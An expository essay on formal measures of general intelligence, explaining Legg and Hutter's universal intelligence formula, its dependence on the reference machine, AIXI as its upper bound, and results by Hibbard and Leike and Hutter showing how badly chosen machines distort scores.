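# Measuring general intelligence across goals and worlds, and how many valid measures there can be

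## What is being measured, and the choices a measure has to make

A measure of general intelligence is a rule that gives an agent a score, or a place in a ranking, for how well it achieves goals across many different situations. Researchers in artificial intelligence want a measure that covers people, animals and machines. IQ tests don't work for this because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people, and the questions are written for humans. A program with a few routines for continuing number sequences and matching shapes might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

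The best-known measure of this kind comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists now at Google DeepMind. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) relies on the measure, though not literally, to give some formal grounding to talk of human-level and superhuman AI.

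The definition condenses some seventy older ones. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers these from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and identifies three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual interacting with its surroundings, it has to do with success at some objective, and it depends on how well the individual adapts when objectives and surroundings change. The definition deliberately omits memory, reasoning and learning. An agent that lacked them would fail in many situations, so the definition covers them indirectly, and it also leaves room for capacities that humans do not have.

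The psychologist Anne Anastasi's definition, also in the collection, fits less easily. She called intelligence a composite of the several functions a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. Legg and Hutter reply that a culture is just part of the environment. Their reply doesn't really address the difficulty that a composite of several functions may have no single scale. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) nevertheless counts the Legg–Hutter type of definition among those closest to a consensus.

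### Agents, worlds and rewards

Most of the vocabulary can be introduced with a small gambling game, Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and then the game repeats.

The player is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The system that tosses the coins and pays out is the world (most papers write "environment"). Each guess is an action, and seeing how the coins landed is an observation. The payment, $0 or $1, is the reward, a number for how well the agent is doing at that step. The agent's policy is its full rule for choosing actions. It specifies which action the agent takes, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of play. "Always guess 1" is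 a policy, and so is "guess 1 for twenty rounds while counting heads, then switch to 2 for good if more than two thirds of the tosses came up heads".

An agent's value in a world is the total reward it can expect to collect there. With fair coins, exactly one head turns up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Over 100 rounds, the stubborn player who always guesses 1 can expect $50, which no policy can beat. The counting player averages about 40 cents less, because an unusual run of flips occasionally makes it switch guesses. Now suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up 81% of the time and exactly one head only 18%, so the stubborn player's value falls to $18, while the counting player's is about $68.

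The stubborn player does slightly better on the fair coins alone. The counting player's ability shows only in the second world, which is why the definition requires a wide range of worlds.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) uses rewards to represent goals because a tester has to let the agent know what to achieve without assuming that it understands language. Animal trainers solve the same problem with treats. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get more treats, but the trainer can give them for nearly any trick. The set-up also assumes little about how the agent works inside. The agent could be a learning program, a person pressing buttons, or an enormous table of prepared answers.

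### Definitions that add efficiency

Many people feel that this leaves out efficiency. An agent that reaches its goal after trying every possibility seems less clever than one that gets there in three steps. Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection include efficiency. Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Pei Wang defines it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains general intelligence as a capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization".

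In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimization power in bits. The number of bits depends on what share of all possible world states are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it brought about. If the share is one in a million, the agent exerted about 20 bits, because halving twenty times gives roughly a millionth. Yudkowsky then divides by the resources used, and on that basis ranks human engineers far above natural selection, which needed a global ecosystem and a very long time. In a comment under the essay, a reader makes the case for some such correction by pointing out that exhaustive search is usually the "best" method if time and resources are ignored.

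Division is a crude way to make the correction, though. The economist Robin Hanson objected that it makes little sense, and Yudkowsky, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, conceded that it was "a very naive method". The example there compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are identical, even though the second mind used only twice as many operations to hit a target about a trillion times smaller.

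Legg and Hutter leave resources out of the definition of intelligence. If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, they argue, mentioning them is superfluous. If they are not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines built on it are intelligent. They add that nobody would consider a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. The rat is a good example against dividing by brain size, but it does less to answer the complaint about exhaustive search, which concerns how an agent finds its answers and not how much hardware it has. Their own measure does penalize the use of one resource, experience, since an agent that learns slowly collects less reward while it learns.

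*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark made of unfamiliar interactive environments, defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment on first contact. The paper treats that number as a stand-in for data, time, computing and risk together, and calls this an "opinionated decision". A system that computes for an hour between moves therefore scores the same as one that moves at once, if both take the same number of actions.

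### Program length and the reference machine

Several measures decide how much each world counts by how simple it is. They usually judge this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which a line or two of code can print by repeating "print 0" a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost always has a complexity of around a trillion bits, because the shortest program that prints it must contain the record more or less digit by digit.

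A world also has a complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that can simulate it. The program for the Two Coins Game is short: it tosses two coins, compares the number of heads with the agent's guess, and gives a reward if they match. A complex world isn't necessarily difficult, because it can have intricate rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A task that takes 500 bits of code on one machine may take 300 on another that has a convenient instruction built in. Quoting a Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires naming a reference machine, the universal computer on which program lengths are counted. A universal computer can imitate any other, given the right program. The choice of machine has a limited effect because the imitating program has a fixed length. If 1,000 bits of code let machine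 A imitate machine B, the shortest program for any task is at most 1,000 bits longer on A than on B, which is negligible for a program of a trillion bits.

It is not negligible next to a simple world that takes 50 bits to describe, and simple worlds count most in Legg and Hutter's measure. They acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but they had found no elegant way to single out one machine. Alexander, in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), gives dependence on a reference machine as one of two reasons for wanting a different way to compare agents. Almost two decades after the original paper, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still write that the issue may matter in practice.

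Another limitation is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The obvious method would be to run all the shorter programs and see what they print, but some programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify which ones. A measure that uses Kolmogorov complexity is therefore useful for theoretical reasoning, but a tester has to replace the complexity with an approximation.

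### Five choices

People who agree on the informal definition still have to make five choices to turn it into a number: which worlds to include and how to weight them, which goals to include, where the agent ends and its environment begins, which resources to count against the agent, and how to combine the results.

A computer could simulate infinitely many worlds, so a measure cannot weight them all equally and still reach a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler worlds more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their effort to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of worlds but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This position is coherent, so one can accept their definition of intelligence without accepting their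 weights. Genewein and colleagues mention another option, which is to keep only tasks of current and future human interest.

In the Two Coins Game, the payout rule is part of the world, so it is easy to overlook that the goal is also a choice. If the game instead paid a dollar for every wrong guess, the best policy would change even though the coins stayed the same. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) separates goals from worlds and weights them independently. A deeper worry is that some agents may not pursue reward at all. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the standard theory models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and aims to extend the theory to agents with other goals.

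Anyone designing a measure has to decide where the agent ends and the world begins. Rewards can seem to belong inside the agent. Pain, for example, is a kind of negative reward that arises inside the person who touches the stove. But if the agent controlled its own rewards, a perfect agent would simply give itself the maximum forever, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They think it would be more accurate to treat the goal system as separate from both agent and world, but they include it in the world for convenience. For today's AI, the agent's boundary also depends on whether training is included. Genewein and colleagues argue that the theoretical ideal is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training procedure. A finished model is a different thing to measure because it has already absorbed its training data.

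The dispute over efficiency concerns the fourth choice, and a measure that accounts for efficiency must also specify which resources count. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) combines time, space and energy into computational effort and adjusts performance for it, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* counts moves. An agent that computes for a long time but makes few moves will therefore look better on *ARC-AGI-3* than on Goertzel's measure. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and treats the resource budget, along with the distribution of tasks, as part of the meaning of any claim that a system is general.

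The last choice is how to combine results across tasks. A weighted average is common, but *The Relativity of AGI* also defines a rule that scores an agent by the level of performance it reaches on at least a set share of tasks, such as 90%. Under that rule, an excellent result on one task cannot make up for widespread failure. Averaging has another problem when the results come from different worlds. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) observes that weighting and adding such results assumes they are comparable, and it is not obvious what would make 0.6 in a negotiation the same amount of success as 0.6 at chess.

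### A specialist and a generalist

The choices matter most when agents are good at different things. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess and nothing else, with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action was rewarded after which observation. They rank the basic learner higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many worlds where Deep Blue fails. MIRI describes a harder case, a "Kludge AI" assembled from the best narrow programs available. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI says it lacks general intelligence because it might not cope with new problems or transfer what it learned between fields, but admits that its mix of strengths and weaknesses resembles an individual human's.

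A made-up example with small numbers lets us change one choice at a time and see what happens. Agent S is a specialist and agent G is a generalist. There are three worlds, each with its own fixed goal, and values run from 0 (no reward) to 1 (the maximum possible reward).

| Agent | Value in world 1 | Value in world 2 | Value in world 3 | Computing used in each world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (specialist) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 unit |
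| G (generalist) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 units |

S is well ahead in world 1 and well behind in the other two worlds, and it uses a quarter as much computing. Which of the two is more intelligent?

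## How Legg and Hutter's measure is built

The specialist S narrowly beats the generalist G on Legg and Hutter's measure if the three worlds have complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits. With other complexities, G could win. The decisions behind the measure about rewards, time, worlds and weights explain why.

### Precursors

Legg and Hutter think that Gregory Chaitin may have been the first to suggest, in 1982, that complexity theory could supply a formal test of intelligence. In 1998 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo built one, the C-test. Its questions look like those of an IQ test, such as finding the next letter after a, d, g, j (it is m), but a formula fixes how complex each series is. This one has complexity 9, and the hardest published examples reach 14. People have taken the C-test, with sensible results. Legg and Hutter object that test-takers only watch a series and predict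 it, whereas success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

The other precursor is the "intelligence order relation" that Hutter proposed in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Under this relation, one agent is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward, averaged over all computable worlds with the simple ones weighted most, is at least as high after every possible history. If one agent does better after some histories and the other does better after others, neither ranks above the other. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, Legg and Hutter (2005) sketched in two pages a measure that puts every agent on one scale, and they argued for it at length in their 2007 paper.

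### Rewards in place of stated goals

A tester can use rewards to set a goal for an agent that doesn't understand language. A designer could instead build a goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one goal.

In the formal set-up, the agent and the world take turns without end. On each turn, the world sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Since the rewards come from the world, setting a new task only requires writing a new world. But when an agent collects little reward, the rewards alone don't show whether it failed at the task or never worked out what the task was, a problem Legg and Hutter know from research on animals.

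### Early and late rewards

Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every round. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get.

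The usual solution is a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each round of delay. At a rate of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten rounds ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds ahead. In effect, the agent plans about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this because for every planning horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Each rate would also produce a different measure, and they want "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions" that changes with a free parameter.

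Legg and Hutter also considered dividing each round's reward by the square of the round number. Under that rule an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, much as people seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. But they found it simpler to admit only worlds whose total reward can never exceed 1, which keeps every value finite without discounting.

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule if it pays a dollar per correct guess forever. One rescaled version gives a hundredth of a unit per correct guess and stops after 100 rounds. With the heavily biased coins, the stubborn player's value is 0.18 and the counting player's about 0.68, the same proportions as before. Another version never stops but gives half a unit for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. The rewards available after round 20 total about a millionth of a unit, so the counting player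 gains almost nothing from the evidence it spends twenty rounds collecting.

The patient and impatient versions of each game both belong to the set of admitted worlds. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) argues that the set therefore represents every possible preference between early and late rewards. That seems right, but the measure still contains a preference, because the value of patience now depends on how much weight each version receives.

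### Only computable worlds

A definition based on a wide range of environments should presumably cover as many as possible. The widest range would include every possible rule for assigning probabilities to observations and rewards. There are too many such rules to list, even in an infinite list, and some have no finite description, so no computer could use them to test an agent. Most would also be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn.

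Legg and Hutter therefore keep only the computable worlds, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. There are still infinitely many of these, with no upper limit on their complexity. They can also involve chance, because the program only has to calculate probabilities, not predict outcomes. For example, no program can predict a typical series of coin tosses, but a very short one can state that heads and tails each have probability one half.

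Some critics object that the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is uncomputable, even for chaotic systems and quantum mechanics. A quantum computer may be faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary one could eventually compute anything it can. Legg and Hutter's better answer holds even if the universe turns out not to be computable. Everything found so far is computable, so a computable approximation of the universe would be very accurate over a huge range of situations, and an agent that copes with computable worlds should cope with ours.

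### Occam's razor supplies the weights

Legg and Hutter must then combine the results from infinitely many worlds. Equal weights would not give a finite total, so their measure weights worlds unequally. They also use this point to answer critics who cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other on average if all problems count equally. The theorem assumes equal weights, so it doesn't apply to their measure.

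So some worlds must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter choose which ones by taking the agent's point of view. An agent never knows for certain which world it is in, and many hypotheses fit what it has seen. Someone shown the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will continue with 10. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. Both rules fit the data, but people answer 10 because they prefer the simpler one, and intelligence tests mark 10 as correct.

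An agent can use Occam's razor correctly and still fail. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets a note only by answering "Yes". After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will be saying "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in round 13. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but nobody would call that intelligent. The measure should therefore reward correct use of the razor on average, even though the razor fails in some worlds. Giving simple worlds more weight does this, because an agent that prefers simple explanations will then usually be right in the worlds that count most towards its score.

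Legg adds that the razor doesn't always favour the simplest hypothesis. If one simple hypothesis predicts one outcome and many slightly more complex ones predict another, the complex ones may be more probable taken together.

This step is more open to dispute than the earlier ones. Legg and Hutter restrict the measure to computable worlds for a practical reason, since nobody could run a test in the others. But Occam's razor is a principle about what an agent should believe, and they use it to set how much each world counts towards the agent's score.

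### Complexity and difficulty

Legg and Hutter weight worlds by simplicity rather than ease. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard, an intricate world that always gives full reward is as easy as a world can be. Their measure gives this world very little weight because it is intricate, though weighting by ease would make it count heavily.

Legg and Hutter weight worlds by simplicity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole world, including the parts that don't affect reward. A simple world and an intricate one that both always give the maximum reward are equally easy, but an agent that has seen nothing yet should still consider the simple one more probable. Legg calls this a fairly strict reading of the razor and concedes that weighting worlds by how simple their simplest good solution is may have some merit. Algorithms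 that combine the predictions of many "experts" can do something similar, and it can work well in practice.

The razor also leaves open how much more a simple world should count. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's 2007 exposition of the underlying theory, notes that any weight that falls as complexity rises would respect the principle, so long as the weights also behave like probabilities. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each additional bit of complexity, since a bit has two possible values. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for every bit, the chance of producing one particular 10-bit program would be 1 in 1,024, which is the weight of a world with a complexity of 10 bits. The weights of all the worlds add up to at most 1 because no complete program is the beginning of another.

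### The formula

Put together, these decisions give the definition of universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every world μ in E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.
- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy.
- μ is a single world, and E is the set of all computable worlds whose total reward never exceeds 1.
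- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the world, in bits, on a chosen reference machine (a different machine gives different weights).
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the world.
- V(π, μ) is the agent's value in that world.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the worlds.

The formula has no separate symbol for the goal because each world contains its own. Legg points out that the sum, which is the agent's universal intelligence, is the reward the agent can expect before it is placed in a randomly drawn world. Simpler worlds are more likely to be drawn.

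For S and G the calculation is short:

| World | Complexity | Weight | Contribution to S's score | Contribution to G's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225 | 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.025 | 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.075 |
| 3 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 × 1/16 ≈ 0.006 | 0.6 × 1/16 ≈ 0.038 |
| Total | | | about 0.256 | about 0.238 |

S leads by 0.4 in world 1, while G leads by 0.4 in world 2 and by 0.5 in world 3. But a lead in world 1 counts twice as much as one in world 2 and four times as much as one in world 3, so the specialist scores slightly higher overall. The amount of computing each agent used does not affect its score.

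### The test cases

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of agents whose ranking seems obvious. The lowest in the series is an agent that acts at random. Its score is low because it doesn't exploit even the plainest regularities, but it is above zero because some worlds give reward whatever the agent does. Only agents that try to fail would score lower.

Deep Blue also scores low, because it excels only at chess, which has a small weight. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. S avoids a low score in the example only because it specialises in the simplest world.

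Nine times out of ten, the table-learning agent takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. This is enough for Legg and Hutter to rank it above the random agent, and they also rank it above Deep Blue.

Legg describes an agent that can learn to predict only two kinds of sequence, endless zeros and endless ones. It fails at nearly everything else, but it outranks Deep Blue because its two worlds have very short programs. Legg admits that one would expect the reverse, but replies that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any human who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. The case shows how heavily the formula favours simple problems. Legg also accepts that, by this measure, AI went backwards as researchers moved from simple general systems to narrow specialised ones.

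Two small worlds then distinguish the table-learning agent from better ones. The alternating-action world has two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. In round k the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. If rewards begin in round 2, an agent that always switches collects 1/2 in total, and a random agent can expect 1/4. The table-learning agent cannot find the pattern because its table doesn't include the previous action, but an agent whose table covers the last two rounds can.

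The other world has a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, and sliding in round k earns 2^(−k). An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, while one that always climbs collects 1/3. Both table agents look only one reward ahead, so they stay at the bottom except when a random action sends them up. A third agent picks its action by the sum of the next two rewards it expects, so it climbs.

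The resulting order, from lowest to highest, is the random agent, the table-learning agent, its longer-memory version, and the agent that looks two rewards ahead. This order is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it only informally. They say that the better agent has the higher value "in general" or in almost all worlds, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, a short program can imitate the table-learning agent, work out which of two actions its table favours, and reward only the other one. In that world the random agent is rewarded half the time and the table-learning agent about one time in twenty. Longer memory can also hurt, because a bigger table takes longer to fill and some worlds give rewards early. A proof would have to show that the weighted losses in such worlds are smaller than the weighted gains elsewhere. Legg and Hutter say that it is usually difficult to establish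 which of two more complex agents scores higher.

### AIXI as the upper limit

Legg and Hutter can prove that an agent called AIXI scores highest on their measure. AIXI starts by treating every computable world as possible, with the world's weight as its initial probability. As observations and rewards arrive, it shifts probability towards the worlds in which they were most likely. Before each action, it considers every possible continuation, works out how likely each one is and how much reward it would bring, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

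No agent can score higher than AIXI, because universal intelligence is an agent's expected reward in a world drawn at random, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises expected reward under the same probabilities. As Legg notes, the original AIXI discounts future rewards, so the proof applies to a version that drops the discounting and considers only worlds with a total reward of at most 1.

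Even this agent does not get full reward in every world. Hutter's 2000 paper gives an example of two worlds in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action A leads to "heaven", where the agent always gets full reward, and action B leads to "hell", where it gets none. In the other, the actions are swapped. If the worlds have weights 1/4 and 1/8, no agent can collect more than 1/4 from the pair, because it must act before it has any evidence of which world it is in. The upper limit on universal intelligence is therefore the highest weighted total reward that a single agent can get across all worlds.

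AIXI's top rank is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an order relation that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter's retrospective, presents the measure, the order relation and AIXI as products of one theory. Legg acknowledges that a ranking with AIXI on top by construction still needs an argument that it ranks intelligence, which is why he starts from the informal definition and formalises it piece by piece. The case for the measure therefore depends on those pieces.

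If some agent eventually learns to act optimally in every world of a given class, then an agent built like AIXI for that class will too. Legg shows that this covers many standard problems, including a broad family of worlds in which every mistake can be repaired. As he notes, the theorem doesn't establish how quickly the agent learns. Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every world and better in at least one. This is a weaker distinction than it sounds, because S and G have the same property relative to each other, since neither does at least as well as the other in all three worlds.

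### Why nobody can compute the score

The formula needs the exact Kolmogorov complexity of every world, but Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Hutter's exposition explains that one can only approach it from above. Someone who finds a 300-bit program for a world knows that the world's complexity is at most 300 bits, but a shorter program may turn up and raise the world's weight. AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, is uncomputable for the same reason, so nobody can build it.

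Legg and Hutter defend an uncomputable definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice statisticians run many tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence that follows a fixed pattern and passes them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and look for better tests of it. The same would apply to intelligence, because if it were defined by a fixed set of tasks, people could write programs just for those tasks.

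The comparison is a good reason to separate the definition from the test. It doesn't guarantee that a test on a limited sample of worlds would come close to the true score, and the 2007 paper contains no scores for real systems and doesn't place humans on the scale. A person should do well in very simple worlds, but much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses, and most computable worlds provide nothing like that information. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms of the time, and said it was difficult to know without experiments.

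## Choosing how much each world counts

The specialist S beat the generalist G by 0.256 to 0.238 when their three worlds had complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits. Suppose a second reference machine makes world 1 one bit longer to describe and world 2 one bit shorter, so the complexities become 3, 2 and 4 bits. G then wins comfortably, although the agents and the worlds have not changed.

| World | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine | Contribution to S's new score | Contribution to G's new score |
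|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.1125 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.00625 | 0.0375 |
| Total | | | about 0.169 | 0.25 |

### The invariance theorem

The usual defence against this arbitrariness is the invariance theorem, by which switching machines changes any world's Kolmogorov complexity by at most c bits. The bound c is the same for every world, however complex, and is set by the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other.

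This is good enough for prediction. Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction that AIXI builds on, assigns and updates weights for hypotheses in the same way that AIXI does for worlds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that if the data follow a fixed computable rule, the total number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the rule's complexity. A worse machine can therefore raise this limit by only a fixed amount, even if the predictions go on forever.

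An intelligence score cannot recover in this way. The complexity is in the exponent, so a difference of c bits can change a world's weight by a factor of up to 2^c. That factor is about a thousand for ten bits and about 10^30 for a hundred. The theorem's limit on how far a score can fall is nearly useless. If c is 10 and an agent scores 0.25 on one machine, the theorem guarantees only a score of at least 0.0002 on the other.

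Even in prediction, the protection covers only an ideal predictor. Its error in a world grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the world's weight, so halving the weight adds only a fixed amount. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors that come close to the ideal, as a trained neural network might. In the worst case, their error also contains a term that doubles whenever the weight halves. If someone trains such a predictor on one machine's weights and tests it on another's, the theorem limits its extra error to the order of c + 4^c × η, where η measures how far the predictor falls short of the ideal. The base is 4 rather than 2 because Li and Teng rescale the weights to add up to 1, which can double the effect of each bit. When c is 10, η is multiplied by about a million. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out a large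 one.

### Half the weight on one world

A tester who wanted a particular result could do much more than swap two worlds. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves that for any world, there is a universal machine that gives that world a weight of one half and gives all the others combined almost none.

The construction is short. Take an ordinary universal machine, pick a world, and allow a margin of error of 0.001. Then define a new machine that treats its programs as follows:

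- The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen world.
- A program that starts with one to ten zeros and then a 1 never produces anything.
- If a program starts with eleven zeros, the new machine drops them and runs the rest exactly as the ordinary machine would.

The new machine is universal, because it can run everything the ordinary one can. The chosen world now has a complexity of 1 bit and so a weight of 1/2. Every other world is eleven bits more complex than before, so their combined weight is at most 1/2,048. An agent's score is therefore half its value in the chosen world, plus less than 0.001.

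Suppose the chosen world is a game of chess against a strong opponent, with a reward of 1 for winning. If Deep Blue wins, it scores about 0.5, nearly the highest score possible on this machine. The table-learning agent, which Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue, scores almost 0.

AIXI can lose in the same way. Hibbard points out that, for any number of rounds, someone could write a world around a table of AIXI's possible moves, so that AIXI gets no reward in those rounds and some other agent gets full reward. If that world has half the weight, the other agent can score higher than AIXI. The proof that AIXI scores highest still holds, because it requires the agent and the measure to use the same machine.

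### Dogmatic AIXI

Leike and Hutter show how far this can go. They discount future rewards and admit slightly more worlds than the original measure does, but the score is still a weighted sum of values. They rely mainly on the fact that a universal weighting can give any computable world a large extra share of the weight and still come from a universal machine, as long as every other world keeps some weight.

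Their simplest example is a world like Hutter's heaven and hell, in which the first action determines all later reward. They give this world a weight of 0.999 and spread the remaining 0.001 over all worlds in the usual way. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, so the score depends almost entirely on one blind choice.

A "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow a chosen policy, which can be anything a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. The prior adds a world that behaves just like the usual mixture of worlds while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Suppose AIXI starts out 99% sure that it is in this added world. As long as it follows the policy, the added world and the usual mixture produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so nothing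 it sees can lower the 99%. Departing from the policy can earn further reward only if AIXI is not in the added world, which it considers 1% likely. If total reward is at most 1, AIXI therefore expects at most about 0.01 from departing, and it will follow the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so.

The policy can be poor. Leike and Hutter describe a bit-prediction game in which AIXI follows a policy that gets every third bit right, while an agent that guesses at random gets half right. Faced with a row of slot machines, AIXI can stay forever at any machine that pays out something.

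Three results about intelligence scores follow:

- An AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score as close as one likes to the minimum on a sensible measure. To prove this, Leike and Hutter pick a computable policy that scores near the minimum and use the dogmatic prior to make AIXI follow it.
- An AIXI built on a sensible machine scores almost zero on some other measure, while better-placed agents score almost 1. That measure puts nearly all the weight on a world in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven.
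- For any computable policy, some measure places it as close as one likes to the maximum. On one such measure, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy there is.

The maximum in the third result is the highest score any agent can get on that measure, and it may be well below 1. The policy ranks highest mainly because the measure penalizes every other policy.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". That is fair if all universal machines are equally acceptable. People who accept the measure usually don't think they are. They can answer that the bad machines are absurd, but then they need a rule that excludes those machines.

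One could instead judge agents by long-run success in every world, a standard that needs no weights and so doesn't depend on a reference machine. Leike proves that an agent using Thompson sampling eventually does about as well as the best policy. The agent picks a world at random, in proportion to how probable it currently thinks each one is, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and then picks again. However, judging only long-run success would ignore everything the agent lost while learning. Leike and Hutter add that an agent can meet a standard of this kind by walking into a trap, because once none of its actions matter, whatever it does is optimal.

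### How contrived the bad machines are

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of a machine that nearly everyone would reject. On an ordinary universal machine, the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. The example machine prints that record when its program is "0" and, when the program starts with "1", runs the rest on the ordinary machine. It is also universal, but on it the record has a complexity of one bit.

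The strange machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the strange one, because the imitating program has to contain the record. One could therefore accept only machines that a trusted machine can imitate with a short program, and perhaps also require that they can imitate the trusted machine with a short program.

Leike and Hutter worked out the lengths of these programs for their own two bad machines, the dogmatic machine and one that makes all agents tie if only the first m rounds count. In the second machine, the first m bits of each program specify the rounds in which the world swaps the agent's two possible actions. The machine gives every pattern of swaps the same weight, so the agent's choices make no difference on average. The table gives upper limits on the lengths, where K(U) is the length of the shortest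 program with which the ordinary machine imitates itself.

| Bad machine | Bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate it | Bits it needs to imitate the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| All agents tie for m rounds | K(U), plus the bits that describe m, plus a constant | m |
| AIXI obeys a policy if it expects more than ε | K(U), plus the bits that describe the policy and ε, plus a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

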